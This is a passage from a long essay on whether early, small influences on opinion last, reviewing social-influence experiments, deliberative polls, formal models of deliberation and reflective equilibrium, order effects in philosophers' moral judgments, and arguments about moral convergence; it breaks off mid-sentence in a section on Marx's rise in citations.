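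A second version with 2,310 people turned the survey into a game. Before giving their own opinion, participants had to pick an explanation for the parties' positions and then predict, for a chance to win $100, which party would agree more. Macy and colleagues expected the game to strengthen social influence, but it weakened it. The first ten answers now correlated with the later ones at 0.42, while the parties' leanings in the worlds without hints correlated with them at 0.69. The researchers think the most likely reason is that picking an explanation drew attention to the statement itself. If so, even brief thought about an issue's content can reduce the effect of early accidents. However, the design changed several things at once, and they proposed this reason only after seeing the results.

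### Planting a small advantage

In the parallel worlds, early leads arose by chance. Other researchers have planted leads themselves, which shows more directly what a lead does.

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) describe a five-month experiment on a news site where readers rate one another's comments. They randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments one upvote, one downvote or no vote. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, an added upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final rating by 25% on average. An added downvote attracted further downvotes, but as *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* explains, it attracted even more upvotes from readers who seemed to want to make up for it, and these comments ended with about the same ratings as those given no vote.

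Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence in ratings. That is a fair description of a comment's final score, but readers soon move on to other stories, and the comment then keeps whatever lead it had. Its rating might have drifted back if people had kept voting for years. The effect appeared under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics or general news, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference.

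In 2014, Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues tried larger gifts on four websites, choosing the recipients at random. They gave money to new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, "very helpful" ratings to product reviews on Epinions, awards to productive Wikipedia editors and a dozen signatures to petitions on Change.org. The percentages below come from Healy (2014), *Success breeds success up to a point*, and from an account by the State University of New York (SUNY).

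| Website | What the recipients could get from others | Without the gift | With the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | At least one further donation | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions | A "very helpful" rating | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia | At least one further award | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org | At least one further signature | 52% | 66% |

Larger gifts helped little more than small ones. In a further trial on Kickstarter, 32% of projects without a planted donor received money from someone else, compared with 74% of those with one planted donor and 87% of those with four. The difference between one donor and four was not statistically significant. People probably see a first donation as a sign that somebody takes the project seriously, and a fourth adds little to that.

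The evidence was weakest for petitions, so van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues posted 400 petitions that differed only in tightly controlled ways. Planting more signatures brought in more real ones, but the effect was small. They conclude in *Success breeds success in collective political behavior* that visible signature counts may play only a minor role in the success of collective action.

### False leads that erode

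An early lead can attract extra followers and still shrink. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) gives an example. Suppose only 15% of people would choose option A over option B by themselves, but by accident 95% of the first choosers took A. If newcomers settle halfway between their own preference and what they see, 55% of them choose A. Influence is strong here, since it raises A's share of new choices from 15% to 55%, but A would need at least 95% of them to keep its lead from shrinking. A's overall share therefore falls, the next newcomers see a smaller lead, and B eventually overtakes A.

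By this test, most of the classic experiments on conformity show early leads shrinking. Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People repeated the wrong answer in 37% of cases, but in only 9% when one other person had given the right one. In laboratory experiments on information cascades, people copied earlier guesses too little for an error to last, even where the theory says they should ignore their own evidence and copy. When 90% of earlier guesses were wrong, 77% of the next guesses were wrong, and when 64% of earlier guesses were wrong, 57% of the next were.

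Van de Rijt also reanalyzed the music market. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and measured how closely each half's ranking of songs matched the ranking among independent visitors. In the first experiment, the average correlation over the eight worlds rose from 0.63 to 0.78, almost the 0.79 expected if nobody had influenced anyone. In the second, where the site sorted songs by popularity, it rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, against an expected 0.75, and in one world it fell. He describes the correction as close to complete in both experiments, which seems right for the first but optimistic for the second.

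In *Leading the Herd Astray*, an experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' popularity ranking by giving the most popular song the download count of the least popular, and so on down the list. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But van de Rijt found that whenever the switch had favoured the worse song of a pair, that song's advantage shrank before the experiment ended. Among the later participants, the song moved from first place to last beat the song it had swapped places with by 99 downloads to 58 in one world, and was almost level with it, at 75 to 74, in the other.

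He then ran an experiment with 5,068 participants, long enough for a lead to disappear. They made seven choices between pairs of options such as wallpapers, songs, fictitious presidential candidates and environmental proposals. In each pair, between 31% and 41% of the people who saw no vote counts preferred option A. The others saw a count that began with about 93% for A, for example 120 votes to 9. Roughly half of the first hundred of them chose A. In all seven cases, B later took the lead and kept it.

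How long a false lead lasts depends on its size. If A starts 111 votes ahead and 42% of newcomers choose it, B gains 16 votes on A in every hundred and needs about 700 choices to catch up. If people respond only to percentages, a false lead ten times as large takes ten times as long to erase. Somebody with enough money to fake a million votes could therefore profit from the lead for a long time before it disappeared.

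In the Kickstarter trial, projects with four planted donors attracted about eight times as many further donations as those with none, but van de Rijt reports that they were no more likely to reach their funding goal.

### What decides between the two

As in the urn models, an option's lead grows only while its share of new choices is larger than its share of past ones. Suppose A is the less popular of two options when both have been chosen equally often. A can then keep a lasting majority only if, at some size of lead, newcomers choose it more often than earlier people did.

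Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, point out that people may care about which of two options, A or B, is ahead, however slightly. They compare d, how much more often people choose B than A when the counts are level, with M, the jump in the chance that someone chooses A when it goes from just behind to just ahead. If M is greater than d, an early lead for A can last.

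For example, suppose that 45% of people choose A when the counts are level, so d is 10 points. If 35% choose A when it is just behind and 55% when it is just ahead, M is 20 points. Once A has a 51% share, 55% of newcomers choose it, and if the exact size of the lead makes no further difference, its share settles at 55%. If the two figures are instead 42% and 48%, M is only 6 points. Only 48% of newcomers then choose A when it has a 51% share, so it loses its lead. Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalysed three parallel-worlds experiments, on political preferences, matters of fact and matters of taste. They found that the less appealing option could keep its lead when M was greater than d, but rarely did otherwise.

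This largely reconciles Macy's results with van de Rijt's. Macy's participants saw only a colour, which looked the same whether a party was ahead by one point or by fifty, and the statements had little intrinsic appeal to either party. Van de Rijt's participants saw exact counts, and B was 19 to 38 points more popular than A to begin with. Macy and colleagues compared the first, middle and last thirds of their participants and found no sign that the worlds were converging, though they accept that convergence might have come later. They also argue that a colour is the more realistic signal, because people usually know which party supports a policy but seldom know by how much. That is convincing for political identity, but someone choosing a doctor or a textbook may have better information about the size of a lead.

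Leads also last when people never come across the alternative. In another part of van de Rijt's experiment, each newcomer saw only what two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. If both had picked A, the computer recorded another choice of A. With A at 93%, about 86% of newcomers see only A, 13% see both options and fewer than 1% see only B. If 55% of those who see both choose A, it gets nearly 94% of the new choices and its lead grows. A can therefore keep its share if just over half of the people who see both options choose it, whereas it would need 93% of them if everyone saw both. This happened in two of the seven cases, the candidates and the environmental proposals, and the false lead became permanent in both. Van de Rijt concludes that lasting bad choices come mostly from restricted access, penalties for deviating and the practical benefits of doing what others do, rather than from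 an urge to imitate.

When people exchange estimates instead of votes, the majority can reverse without anybody switching sides on purpose. Suppose five council members think a bridge will cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 million, and they will build it if the cost is below 5 million. Four of the five are in favour. If they all move far enough towards their average of 10 million, the majority turns against the bridge. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) derives the general rule that the initial majority grows unless the threshold lies between the group's initial median and its final mean, so growth can depend on where somebody happened to set the threshold. If thresholds were picked at random from people's own estimates, groups in the paper's data would meet the condition for growth 79% of the time.

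### When people give reasons

These experiments were all much shorter and less serious than a society's deliberation. Most lasted hours or weeks, and the longest lasted a few months. Many concerned matters of taste, such as wallpaper, where a bad choice in a survey had no consequences. With more at stake, people might check harder and copy less. But newspapers, advertisers and party officials also promote real leads, and Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger outside their market than in it. The participants in the music market and in Macy's worlds also couldn't argue with one another.

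In a deliberative poll, the organisers survey a representative sample, give participants balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed two online deliberative polls in *Beyond Polarization*. The first, in 2022, was about safety in virtual worlds and had 6,342 respondents from 32 countries. The second, in 2023, was about generative AI and had 1,529 respondents. In both, respondents were randomly assigned either to take part in the discussions or only to fill in the two surveys.

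Researchers usually ask whether opinions spread out or draw together, which can hide a lot of movement. Goyal and colleagues added Kendall's τ, which measures whether people keep their places relative to one another. It is the share of pairs of participants in which the same person is still the more favourable one afterwards, minus the share in which the two have swapped. If everyone moves halfway to the average, disagreement shrinks but nobody swaps, so τ is 1. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.6 means that one pair in five has swapped.

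People who had taken part in discussions had a lower τ than those who only took the surveys on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. The spread of opinion narrowed consistently among those who only took the surveys, but among those who deliberated it narrowed on some questions and widened on others. So discussion did more than pull everyone towards the middle, and people's first opinions became less predictive of where they ended up.

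However, a low τ can also come from people answering carelessly the second time, so it doesn't prove persuasion. τ also can't detect a shift that everybody shares. If the briefing material had moved every participant two points in the same direction, τ would still be 1, even though errors from a common source such as a shared briefing don't cancel out.

A 2021 event at 38 American colleges and universities came fairly close to testing whether separate panels given the same question reach the same conclusions. Its 617 participants met in 116 small groups, 60 of them on political reform and 56 on climate and the economy. Goyal and colleagues had a language model code 6,232 statements from the transcripts. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it, even after allowing for their initial opinions, and members who had said nothing about it moved too. The link was stronger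 where speakers justified their views, but not where they raised new points. Groups with the same agenda could therefore move differently depending on what their members happened to say. The study was observational, however, so people who were about to change their minds may have said so first.

A group's make-up also matters. Goyal and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's finding that like-minded people become more extreme when they deliberate together, which enlarges any early lead their shared view had. They also mention a review of eighty papers on deliberation and polarisation, in which about as many papers reported an increase in polarisation as a decrease.

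In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) compared 19 forums, including a citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. They measured whether people who disagree about what to do also disagree, to the same degree, about the underlying considerations. This consistency rose in the vast majority of forums, and rose most where organisers first spent time building the group. The study did not test whether repeated panels on one question would reach the same conclusion. Two juries could both score well on consistency and still recommend different things about the road, if the members of each had come to share a different picture of the problem.

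### Discussion and debate as formal procedures

The order in which people speak can also favour some views. Leyva Galano (2024), in *Anchoring in deliberations of structured groups*, models groups whose members speak in turn for a limited number of rounds and may change their opinions after each speech. In most situations the first speaker has more influence on the outcome than any given later one, and this advantage grows with the number of opinions open to the group. The proof covers large numbers of opinions, and simulations suggest the same for some small numbers. But "most" refers to all the situations the model allows, and real meetings may fall mainly among those where the first speaker has no advantage.

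Rules of argument can remove some kinds of dependence on order. Chung and Duggan (2019), in *A Formal Theory of Democratic Deliberation*, start from a set of positions and a set of arguments, each of which ranks the positions from best to worst. Suppose a town must decide what to do with an empty plot. The argument from cost ranks a park first, the argument from education ranks a library first, and the argument from the housing shortage ranks new homes first.

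In what Chung and Duggan call myopic discussion, any argument can replace the current favourite at any time. A town choosing between a library and a park can favour the library because of education, then the park because of cost, and keep switching forever, so the long-run outcome may be indeterminate.

Constructive discussion adds the rule that once an argument has led the town to accept a proposal, that argument can later support only a proposal that does even better by it. The education argument can put the library in front only once, because no proposal is better for education. Under this rule the discussion has to end, and it ends with a proposal that is best by at least one argument. But if every speaker proposes the best option by their own argument, the last argument raised determines the result, so the result is path dependent.

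The third procedure is a debate between two people with opposite preferences. Ana prefers homes to the library and the library to the park, and Ben has the reverse order. Each picks arguments strategically and can foresee the other's replies. Chung and Duggan prove that such a debate has only one equilibrium outcome, whatever the town's plan was at the start. With an odd number of arguments, one can find that outcome by listing the position each argument ranks first, sorting the list by Ana's preference and taking the middle entry, which here is the library.

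The proof assumes that both debaters know all the arguments, agree on which position each argument favours and have exactly opposed preferences. Ordinary political argument rarely meets any of these conditions. The outcome also depends on who debates. If Ana ranked the park first, the homes second and the library third, and Ben ranked them in the opposite order, the homes would win.

Most importantly, the outcome of the debate doesn't depend on the town's initial plan, but it does depend on which arguments people know. If two more arguments for the park enter the debate between the original Ana and Ben, three of the five then put the park first, and it wins. An early input can therefore change the outcome by adding to those arguments, even if it has no effect on the initial plan.

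## Whether reflection on values brings different starting points together

In Chung and Duggan's debate, Ana and Ben argue about an empty plot without changing what they want from it, but real people do change what they want, often while thinking a question through alone. Moral philosophers mostly do this by a method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as adjusting principles and judgments to each other while considering the arguments and theories that bear on them. Someone starts with judgments about particular cases, looks for principles that explain them, and revises one or the other where they conflict, until everything fits and the person reaches equilibrium. An early input can alter the starting judgments, so its long-run effect depends partly on whether different starting judgments lead to the same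 equilibrium.

### One conflict, two ways out

Suppose someone holds three views about killing. A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person, even to stop rioters from killing five hostages. A bystander may switch a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman instead of five. A bystander on a bridge must not push a man into the trolley's path to save the five. They then consider the principle that we must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else. The principle explains the first and third views but contradicts the second.

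One way to resolve the conflict is to keep the principle and decide that the bystander must leave the switch alone. Another is to keep all three views and find a different principle, such as the doctrine of double effect, on which killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Either way, the person's views end up consistent. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson tried both. For years she accepted that the bystander may turn the trolley and looked for a principle that would explain why, but in 2008 she argued that he may not. The choice also matters outside trolley cases, since the stricter principle would forbid a government to flood a village to save a city.

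Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, two philosophers who doubt that reflective equilibrium is enough to justify moral beliefs, separate two questions. The first is whether one person with one set of starting judgments will always reach the same result. The second is whether people with different starting judgments will reach the same result as one another. If the answer to the first is no, the answer to the second must also be no, because two people could share a starting point and still reach different results. But even if each person would always reach the same result, that result could differ from person to person. Rawls left both questions open, accepting that the judgments people start with, or the "course of reflection itself", might affect where they end up.

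### Simulated reflection

Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun turned the method into a formal model that a computer can run. A simulated person has a set of commitments and a theory, and tries to raise an overall score, which the model calls achievement:

achievement = 0.55 × account + 0.35 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

Account measures how well the theory fits the commitments. Systematicity is high when a theory's few principles imply a lot, and faithfulness is high when the current commitments are close to the original ones. The person picks the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. In a full equilibrium, no other combination of theory and commitments scores higher, and the theory implies exactly what the person believes. In the trolley example, these weights lead to the stricter principle,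 and the simulated person gives up the view that the bystander may turn the trolley.

Simulations published in 2023 ran the model from 26,000 starting points, each concerning seven abstract sentences connected by randomly generated arguments. Of these, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and about three-quarters of those (10,440) led to only one. The others led to more than one because two revisions scored equally well at some stage.

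The simulations paired starting points that concerned the same sentences and arguments. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point had exactly one full equilibrium, and in only 648 of these pairs (27%) was it the same one. Many of the other pairs moved closer together without reaching the same equilibrium. Only 7% of pairs began with compatible commitments, which one person could accept together without contradiction, but 31% of the results were compatible. The demand for systematic theories probably explains most of this increase, since few theories derive many claims from a few principles, and people who want such a theory have few to choose from. The same demand also pushed some pairs apart. About one in six of the pairs that began compatible ended in conflict, because the theories that could have covered both sets of commitments were clumsy, and each person chose a neater one that ruled out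 the other's.

A second set of simulations covered every possible starting point for each of 30 sets of arguments. In the median case, 870 starting points reached a full equilibrium, but they led to only 22 different end points. These end points could be far apart. In all 30 cases, every sentence was true at some end point and false at another.

These results bear only indirectly on small early inputs, because the pairs were random and most began with many disagreements. A small change to a starting point matters only if it leads to a different one of the 22 end points. More similar starting points tended to lead to more similar results, which suggests that small changes usually have small effects. A direct test would change a single commitment and count how often the end point changed. The weights came from a search for values that reliably produce full equilibria, not from studies of people,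 and they give the original commitments only a tenth of the total. Someone more attached to their first convictions would probably keep more of an early influence.

### How identical people can part

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) uses a different model to show that two people can also diverge after starting from exactly the same point. In this model, cases arrive one at a time, and each is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYYN. A person's principle consists of a typical case and a tolerance, which is the share of features that can differ from the typical case in a case the principle still covers. For some cases, the person has an intuition about whether the principle should cover them. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, the person can change the typical case, change the tolerance, ignore the intuition or postpone the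 decision.

Suppose two people describe cases by four yes-or-no features, and both start with a principle that covers any case differing from the typical case, YYYN, in at most one feature. Both feel that the principle should also cover NYYY, which differs in two. One person changes the typical case to NYYN, and the other changes it to YYYY. Each has changed only one feature, and both principles now cover NYYY, but they disagree about six of the sixteen possible cases. Neither person has made a mistake. Because they judge later cases by their revised principles, this one small choice affects many later ones.

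Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated communities of ten people who reflected separately. When the ten began with different principles, they usually reached nearly ten different equilibria. Sharing a starting principle increased agreement, but members diverged more when they had intuitions about more cases, because each conflict gave them another chance to choose differently. Groups agreed most when their members also shared the same habits for resolving conflicts, the same ranking of features, the same number of intuitions and the same order of cases. Even then they did not always agree, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it very unlikely that real people would share so much.

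They argue that their simplifications make the method easier than it is in life, so real people should converge even less. This argument is convincing about whether each person reaches an equilibrium, but less convincing about whether people agree. Their simulated people never reopen a case once they have decided it. That rule guarantees everyone finishes, but makes every early choice permanent. In Beisbart, Betz and Brun's model, people can revise any commitment at any stage, and most successful runs have a unique result.

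Real people also discuss how they reached their views. T. M. Scanlon recommends that two people who have reached different equilibria retrace their reasoning to see whether they began with different judgments, revised them differently or considered different principles. They can then ask who chose better at each point where they diverged. The two people with the typical cases NYYN and YYYY would immediately see where they diverged. After twenty years of reflection, this would be harder to find, and they might decide that both choices were reasonable. Scanlon accepts that two conflicting views can then be equally justified.

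Baumgaertner and Lassiter expect people who shared information to agree much sooner. They mention courts that follow precedent and teachers who tell students which verdict on a thought experiment most philosophers accept. But such agreement can preserve an early accident, much as an information cascade does. If the first generation of philosophers happened to change the typical case to YYYY, their students may all agree on YYYY because their teachers did.

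### Order effects in professional philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral puzzles in different orders to professional philosophers, whose work involves reflection, and to two comparison groups. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as the comparison groups', and it also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

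In a follow-up study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). One was to flip a switch that diverts the boxcar towards one person. The other was either to push someone into its path or to drop them there through a trapdoor.

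Flipping the switch scored 3.2 on average when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The average for pushing someone changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. As a result, people who saw the push first were more likely to rate the two acts as equally bad (45%) than those who saw the switch first (24%).

Expertise didn't reduce the effect of order. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated their two cases equally in one order and 56% in the other. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the problem. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order affected them just as much. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on a philosophy news site, reports that later studies have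 confirmed order effects in philosophers.

The evidence about principles is more mixed, and principles probably matter more in the long run because people apply them to new questions. In the first study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of the double effect after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. In the second, the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, philosophers' views on another principle did depend on which case they had seen. After the trapdoor case, 32% said that it was morally better to harm someone face to face than impersonally, compared with 22% after the push case.

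Knowing about these effects does not seem to be enough to correct for them, although defenders of reflective equilibrium argue that people can learn to do so. In the same study, philosophers faced a well-known choice between a safe rescue plan and a gamble. When the outcomes were described in terms of deaths, 79% chose the gamble, compared with 32% when they were described in terms of lives saved. Philosophers who already knew about such framing effects were no less susceptible to them.

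All of this happened within minutes, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not check whether anyone still held the altered view a week later. They say their result surprised them, and they doubt that Thomson would change her verdict with the order of the cases. Even if order effects last, they largely cancel out in a profession whose members meet the cases in different orders. But if every introductory course began with the switch case, the order would push each new class in the same direction.

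### Oxford, Harvard and the causes of belief

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that where philosophers trained had a lasting influence on what they believed. Those trained at Oxford, as he was, tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. Those trained at Harvard, where W. V. Quine had attacked the distinction, tended to reject it. Cohen could have gone to Harvard, and would then probably have rejected it too. This raises the question of whether he should doubt his belief. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, one of his Gifford lectures, he considers the same problem for politics. He says a strongly political upbringing like his own resembles a religious one, because both produce intense belief in things that other people think are false.

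In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, an essay named after the lecture, Boot replies that Cohen's argument confuses the cause of a belief with the reason for it. A child may believe that seven times eight is 56 only because a teacher said so, but that is no reason to doubt it. The blog post *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008) argues that Cohen should lose confidence if the Harvard philosophers' reasons are as weighty as his and each side is merely more familiar with its own. That seems right, although it's hard for someone trained by one side to judge the other side's reasons impartially.

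These replies concern whether Cohen may keep his belief. Whether an early influence lasts is a separate question that depends only on what caused the belief. Philosophers at both universities could read each other's papers and had whole careers in which to change their minds. If the place of study still predicted their views, reflection did not remove the difference within a lifetime. But Cohen's observation was not a controlled comparison. Students and universities choose each other, so part of the gap may have existed before any teaching began.

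### Present agreement and free parameters

People with very different worldviews already agree about a great deal, such as the value of health, wealth and freedom. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that this is only weak evidence that such people would agree after much more reflection. One reason is that health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants will both support curing diseases. If technology later let them design lives from scratch, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss with few desires, which the second might consider nearly worthless.

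People also have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. In this case agreement that began under pressure became sincere, so even sincere agreement between two groups does not show that reflection brought them together.

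Whether further reflection would extend the agreement depends partly on what morality is. If antirealism is true, there is no moral truth independent of what people think or want, and Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect different people to settle on exactly the same values. Ethics has many of what they call free parameters, choices that neither facts nor logic can settle. Two people might both decide to create as much pleasure as possible and still disagree about what pleasure is, which experiences contain most of it and how to weigh one kind against another. The rules of reflection also contain free parameters, including how much weight to give simplicity and how far to move from one's first convictions. In the simulations, systematicity and faithfulness play these roles, and someone had to choose their weights. Better advice, even from superintelligent AI, could correct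 factual mistakes without telling people which weights to choose.

Full agreement is unlikely when there are many questions to agree on. If two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each of 20 independent questions, they have a 12% chance of agreeing on all of them. With 100 questions, the chance is less than one in 30,000. The real chance should be higher, because moral questions are not independent and a principle that settles one usually settles others. The calculation matters most if full agreement is needed, as Moorhouse and MacAskill believe it is, because they think only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible. Partial agreement can be enough for other purposes. For example, two societies that disagree about the exact value of pleasure could still both forbid torture.

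Free parameters do not by themselves make the outcome sensitive to small influences. Suppose the answer to each of 100 questions depends on which side of a threshold a person starts on, and starting positions are spread evenly. An early input that shifts every starting position by a thousandth of the full range has a 0.1% chance of changing any given answer and about a 10% chance of changing at least one of the hundred. Comparing all the answers with and without the early input may therefore reveal a lasting effect, even though the answer to any particular question will almost always be the same.

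### Moral truth and motivation

If moral realism is true, some moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants, and people who reason well have the same truths to discover. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this makes people more likely to agree in their moral beliefs. They doubt it would lead people to act alike, because the truth might be strange and demand things that hardly anyone wants.

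Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate people by themselves. Externalists think someone can sincerely believe stealing is wrong and be no less inclined to steal. If they are right, everyone could learn the moral truth and many could still ignore it, just as people accept that they ought to give to charity but don't. Internalists think a moral belief always brings some motivation. In that case, people may avoid learning truths that would make them act against their own interests, which could be why many dislike lectures about charity. Avoidance is a plausible obstacle within one lifetime, but it may be harder to keep up for centuries, since children hear arguments their parents avoided.

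Realism and convergence can also be completely independent. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out that a realist and an antirealist could both expect all humans to reach the same ideals after enough reflection, and disagree only about whether those ideals are true. Another realist and another antirealist could both expect permanent disagreement. According to Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, many philosophers nevertheless hold that realism is false if some moral disagreements would persist among people who were rational, open to new evidence and fully informed about everything else. On that view, observing whether such people converge would provide evidence about realism, but nobody has yet observed such people. Knowing whether realism is true would also not be enough to predict what actual people will come to believe.

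### Reflection as a random walk

Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that present agreement means little because people have done so little moral reflection. They compare reflection to a walk in which two people who start at the same spot must still be near each other after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Their diagram shows reflection as an at least partly random walk through the space of possible views.

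How far apart the walkers get, and whether their starting points matter, depends on the kind of walk. Suppose each walker takes 10,000 steps of one metre.

| How they walk | Typical distance apart if they start together | What becomes of a ten-metre gap at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Every step in a random direction | 141 metres | It remains on average, but random movement swamps it |
| In straight lines, with headings one degree apart | 175 metres | It remains, but the difference in heading matters far more |
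| Random steps, but before each one they move 1% of the way back to a common point | 10 metres | It shrinks to about 7 centimetres after 500 steps |

In the first kind of walk, people drift apart, but small early influences hardly change where each person is likely to end up. If two walkers move only forwards or backwards along a road, the one who began ten metres ahead has about a 53% chance of being ahead at the end. So if reflection were a random walk, people's values would diverge widely, but a historian who knew their starting points could predict very little about where each ended up. In Beatty's terms, the outcome would be unpredictable and would depend only slightly on the starting point.

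The second kind makes early influences far more important. A difference of one degree could represent a slight habit of reasoning, such as trusting simple theories a little more than other people do. A book that changes how its reader weighs arguments turns the walker by a degree, whereas one that changes a single opinion only moves the walker a few metres. Similarly, in the chains of learners, the effect of altering one person's view was temporary, but altering every later learner's prior had a permanent effect.

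In the third kind of walk, even a weak pull keeps everyone close together and erases the effect of their starting points. The simulations of reflective equilibrium are evidence for some pull, because pairs ended slightly more alike than they began. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model is more like the first kind, since its identical people scatter by chance. In Goyal and colleagues' deliberative polls, opinions drew together on some questions and spread out on others. Which of the three walks is the best comparison depends on how strong the pull is over centuries of moral reflection, and none of this evidence establishes that.

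### The case for convergence

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that reflection pulls people strongly towards agreement. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he argued that people had only recently begun to study ethics systematically without relying on religion, so it was too early to conclude that they would never agree. If people have barely begun to reflect, their present disagreements are weak evidence of where reflection would lead them, as Moorhouse and MacAskill argue about present agreement.

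In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit claimed that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He attributed much of the existing disagreement to the absence of these conditions, as when people have false beliefs about the facts or a personal interest in one answer. He added that some moral questions may have no definite answer, and that disagreement about those would not count against his claim.

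Parfit also tried to show that three traditions most philosophers thought were opposed were already converging. In his version, followers of Immanuel Kant say that people should act on the principles that everyone could rationally want everyone to accept. Contractualists such as Scanlon choose principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Rule consequentialists choose the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best.

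Parfit's argument starts from the Kantian test. He thought everyone has a reason to want things to go as well as possible, and that this reason is strong enough that even people who would lose out under the best principles could rationally choose them. Any other principles would make things go worse, so at least some people would lack a good enough reason to choose them. Therefore, only the principles that rule consequentialists recommend pass the test. By a similar argument, nobody could reasonably reject these principles. Parfit concluded that Kantians, consequentialists and contractualists had been climbing the same mountain on different sides.

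If Parfit was right that the three traditions agree, this is impressive evidence that reflection brings different starting points together. The traditions began far apart and had criticised one another for generations, so they would be unlikely to agree by chance. But Parfit revised each theory before showing that they agreed, and Susan Wolf objected in the same work that the traditions capture different values that need not be merged into one. The traditions had also never been isolated from one another, so they did not reach agreement independently. Most importantly, they agree that people should follow the principles that make things go best, but not on what "best" means. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values achievement could both accept Parfit's argument and still recommend different principles.

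Michael Smith gave a more general argument in *The Moral Problem*. He thinks that when people argue about what there is reason to do, they are arguing about what everyone would want if fully rational. That makes sense only if fully rational people would want the same things, and people who argue this way may be mistaken. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned draft, quotes his conclusion that we have reason for some confidence in "a convergence in our desires under conditions of full rationality". Smith's evidence is that moral arguments often bring people to agree. Michael Huemer makes a related argument from the worldwide spread of liberal values, which he thinks the discovery of moral truths explains best. The draft also mentions David Sobel, who ties value to idealised desires much as Smith does but thinks convergence unlikely.

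The most persuasive mechanism for convergence may be ordinary experience. Each generation finds severe pain bad without needing a book or a teacher. If having an experience also reveals something about its value, new evidence for moral reflection keeps coming from outside the discussion. In the earlier model of a population that listens both to evidence and to a common source, the effect of a single early push fades under these conditions. Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in this idea but don't think anyone should be confident in it. They also argue that if something in arguments or experiences pulls humans together, it should pull other intelligent beings in the same direction. They therefore think that very broad convergence, or almost none, is more likely than convergence among humans alone.

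Pain teaches people that their own suffering is bad, but caring about a stranger's suffering also takes an argument, or at least sympathy, and people can resist both. Experience also bears on some questions more than on others. If a society came to think torture harmless, its victims would keep contradicting that view as long as they were allowed to speak. But if it came to think that the number of people who are ever born is unimportant, those who were never born could not object, so an early mistake on that question could last much longer.

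## What one book, tool or campaign has been shown to change

Models can't establish how long an early mistake lasts in a real society. Researchers who trace an actual influence need a comparison that approximates what would have happened without it, and they have used rival authors, unpublished encyclopaedia articles and neighbouring towns. Nobody has found such a comparison for the abolition of slavery, so historians argue from the surviving evidence instead.

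### Marx and a blend of his rivals

Karl Marx published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867, and most economists soon rejected its theory that labour determines value. *The Mainstreaming of Marx* (Magness and Makovi 2023) reports that eleven academic journals mentioned Marx 198 times before 1917, about as often as the land reformer Henry George (195) and about half as often as the philosopher Herbert Spencer (407). By 2015, *The Communist Manifesto* appeared 3,856 times in a database of university reading lists, slightly more often than Plato's *Republic*. Magness and Makovi attribute most of this rise to the Russian Revolution of 1917.

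To test this, they needed a Marx whose followers never took over a country. The synthetic control method builds one from other people. Magness and Makovi counted how often the names of more than 200 authors appeared each year in Google's collection of scanned books. A computer then searched for fixed weights, none of them negative and all adding up to one, that made a blend of the other authors follow Marx's own count as closely as possible from 1878 to 1916. It also tried to match him on language, period and politics. The result was roughly

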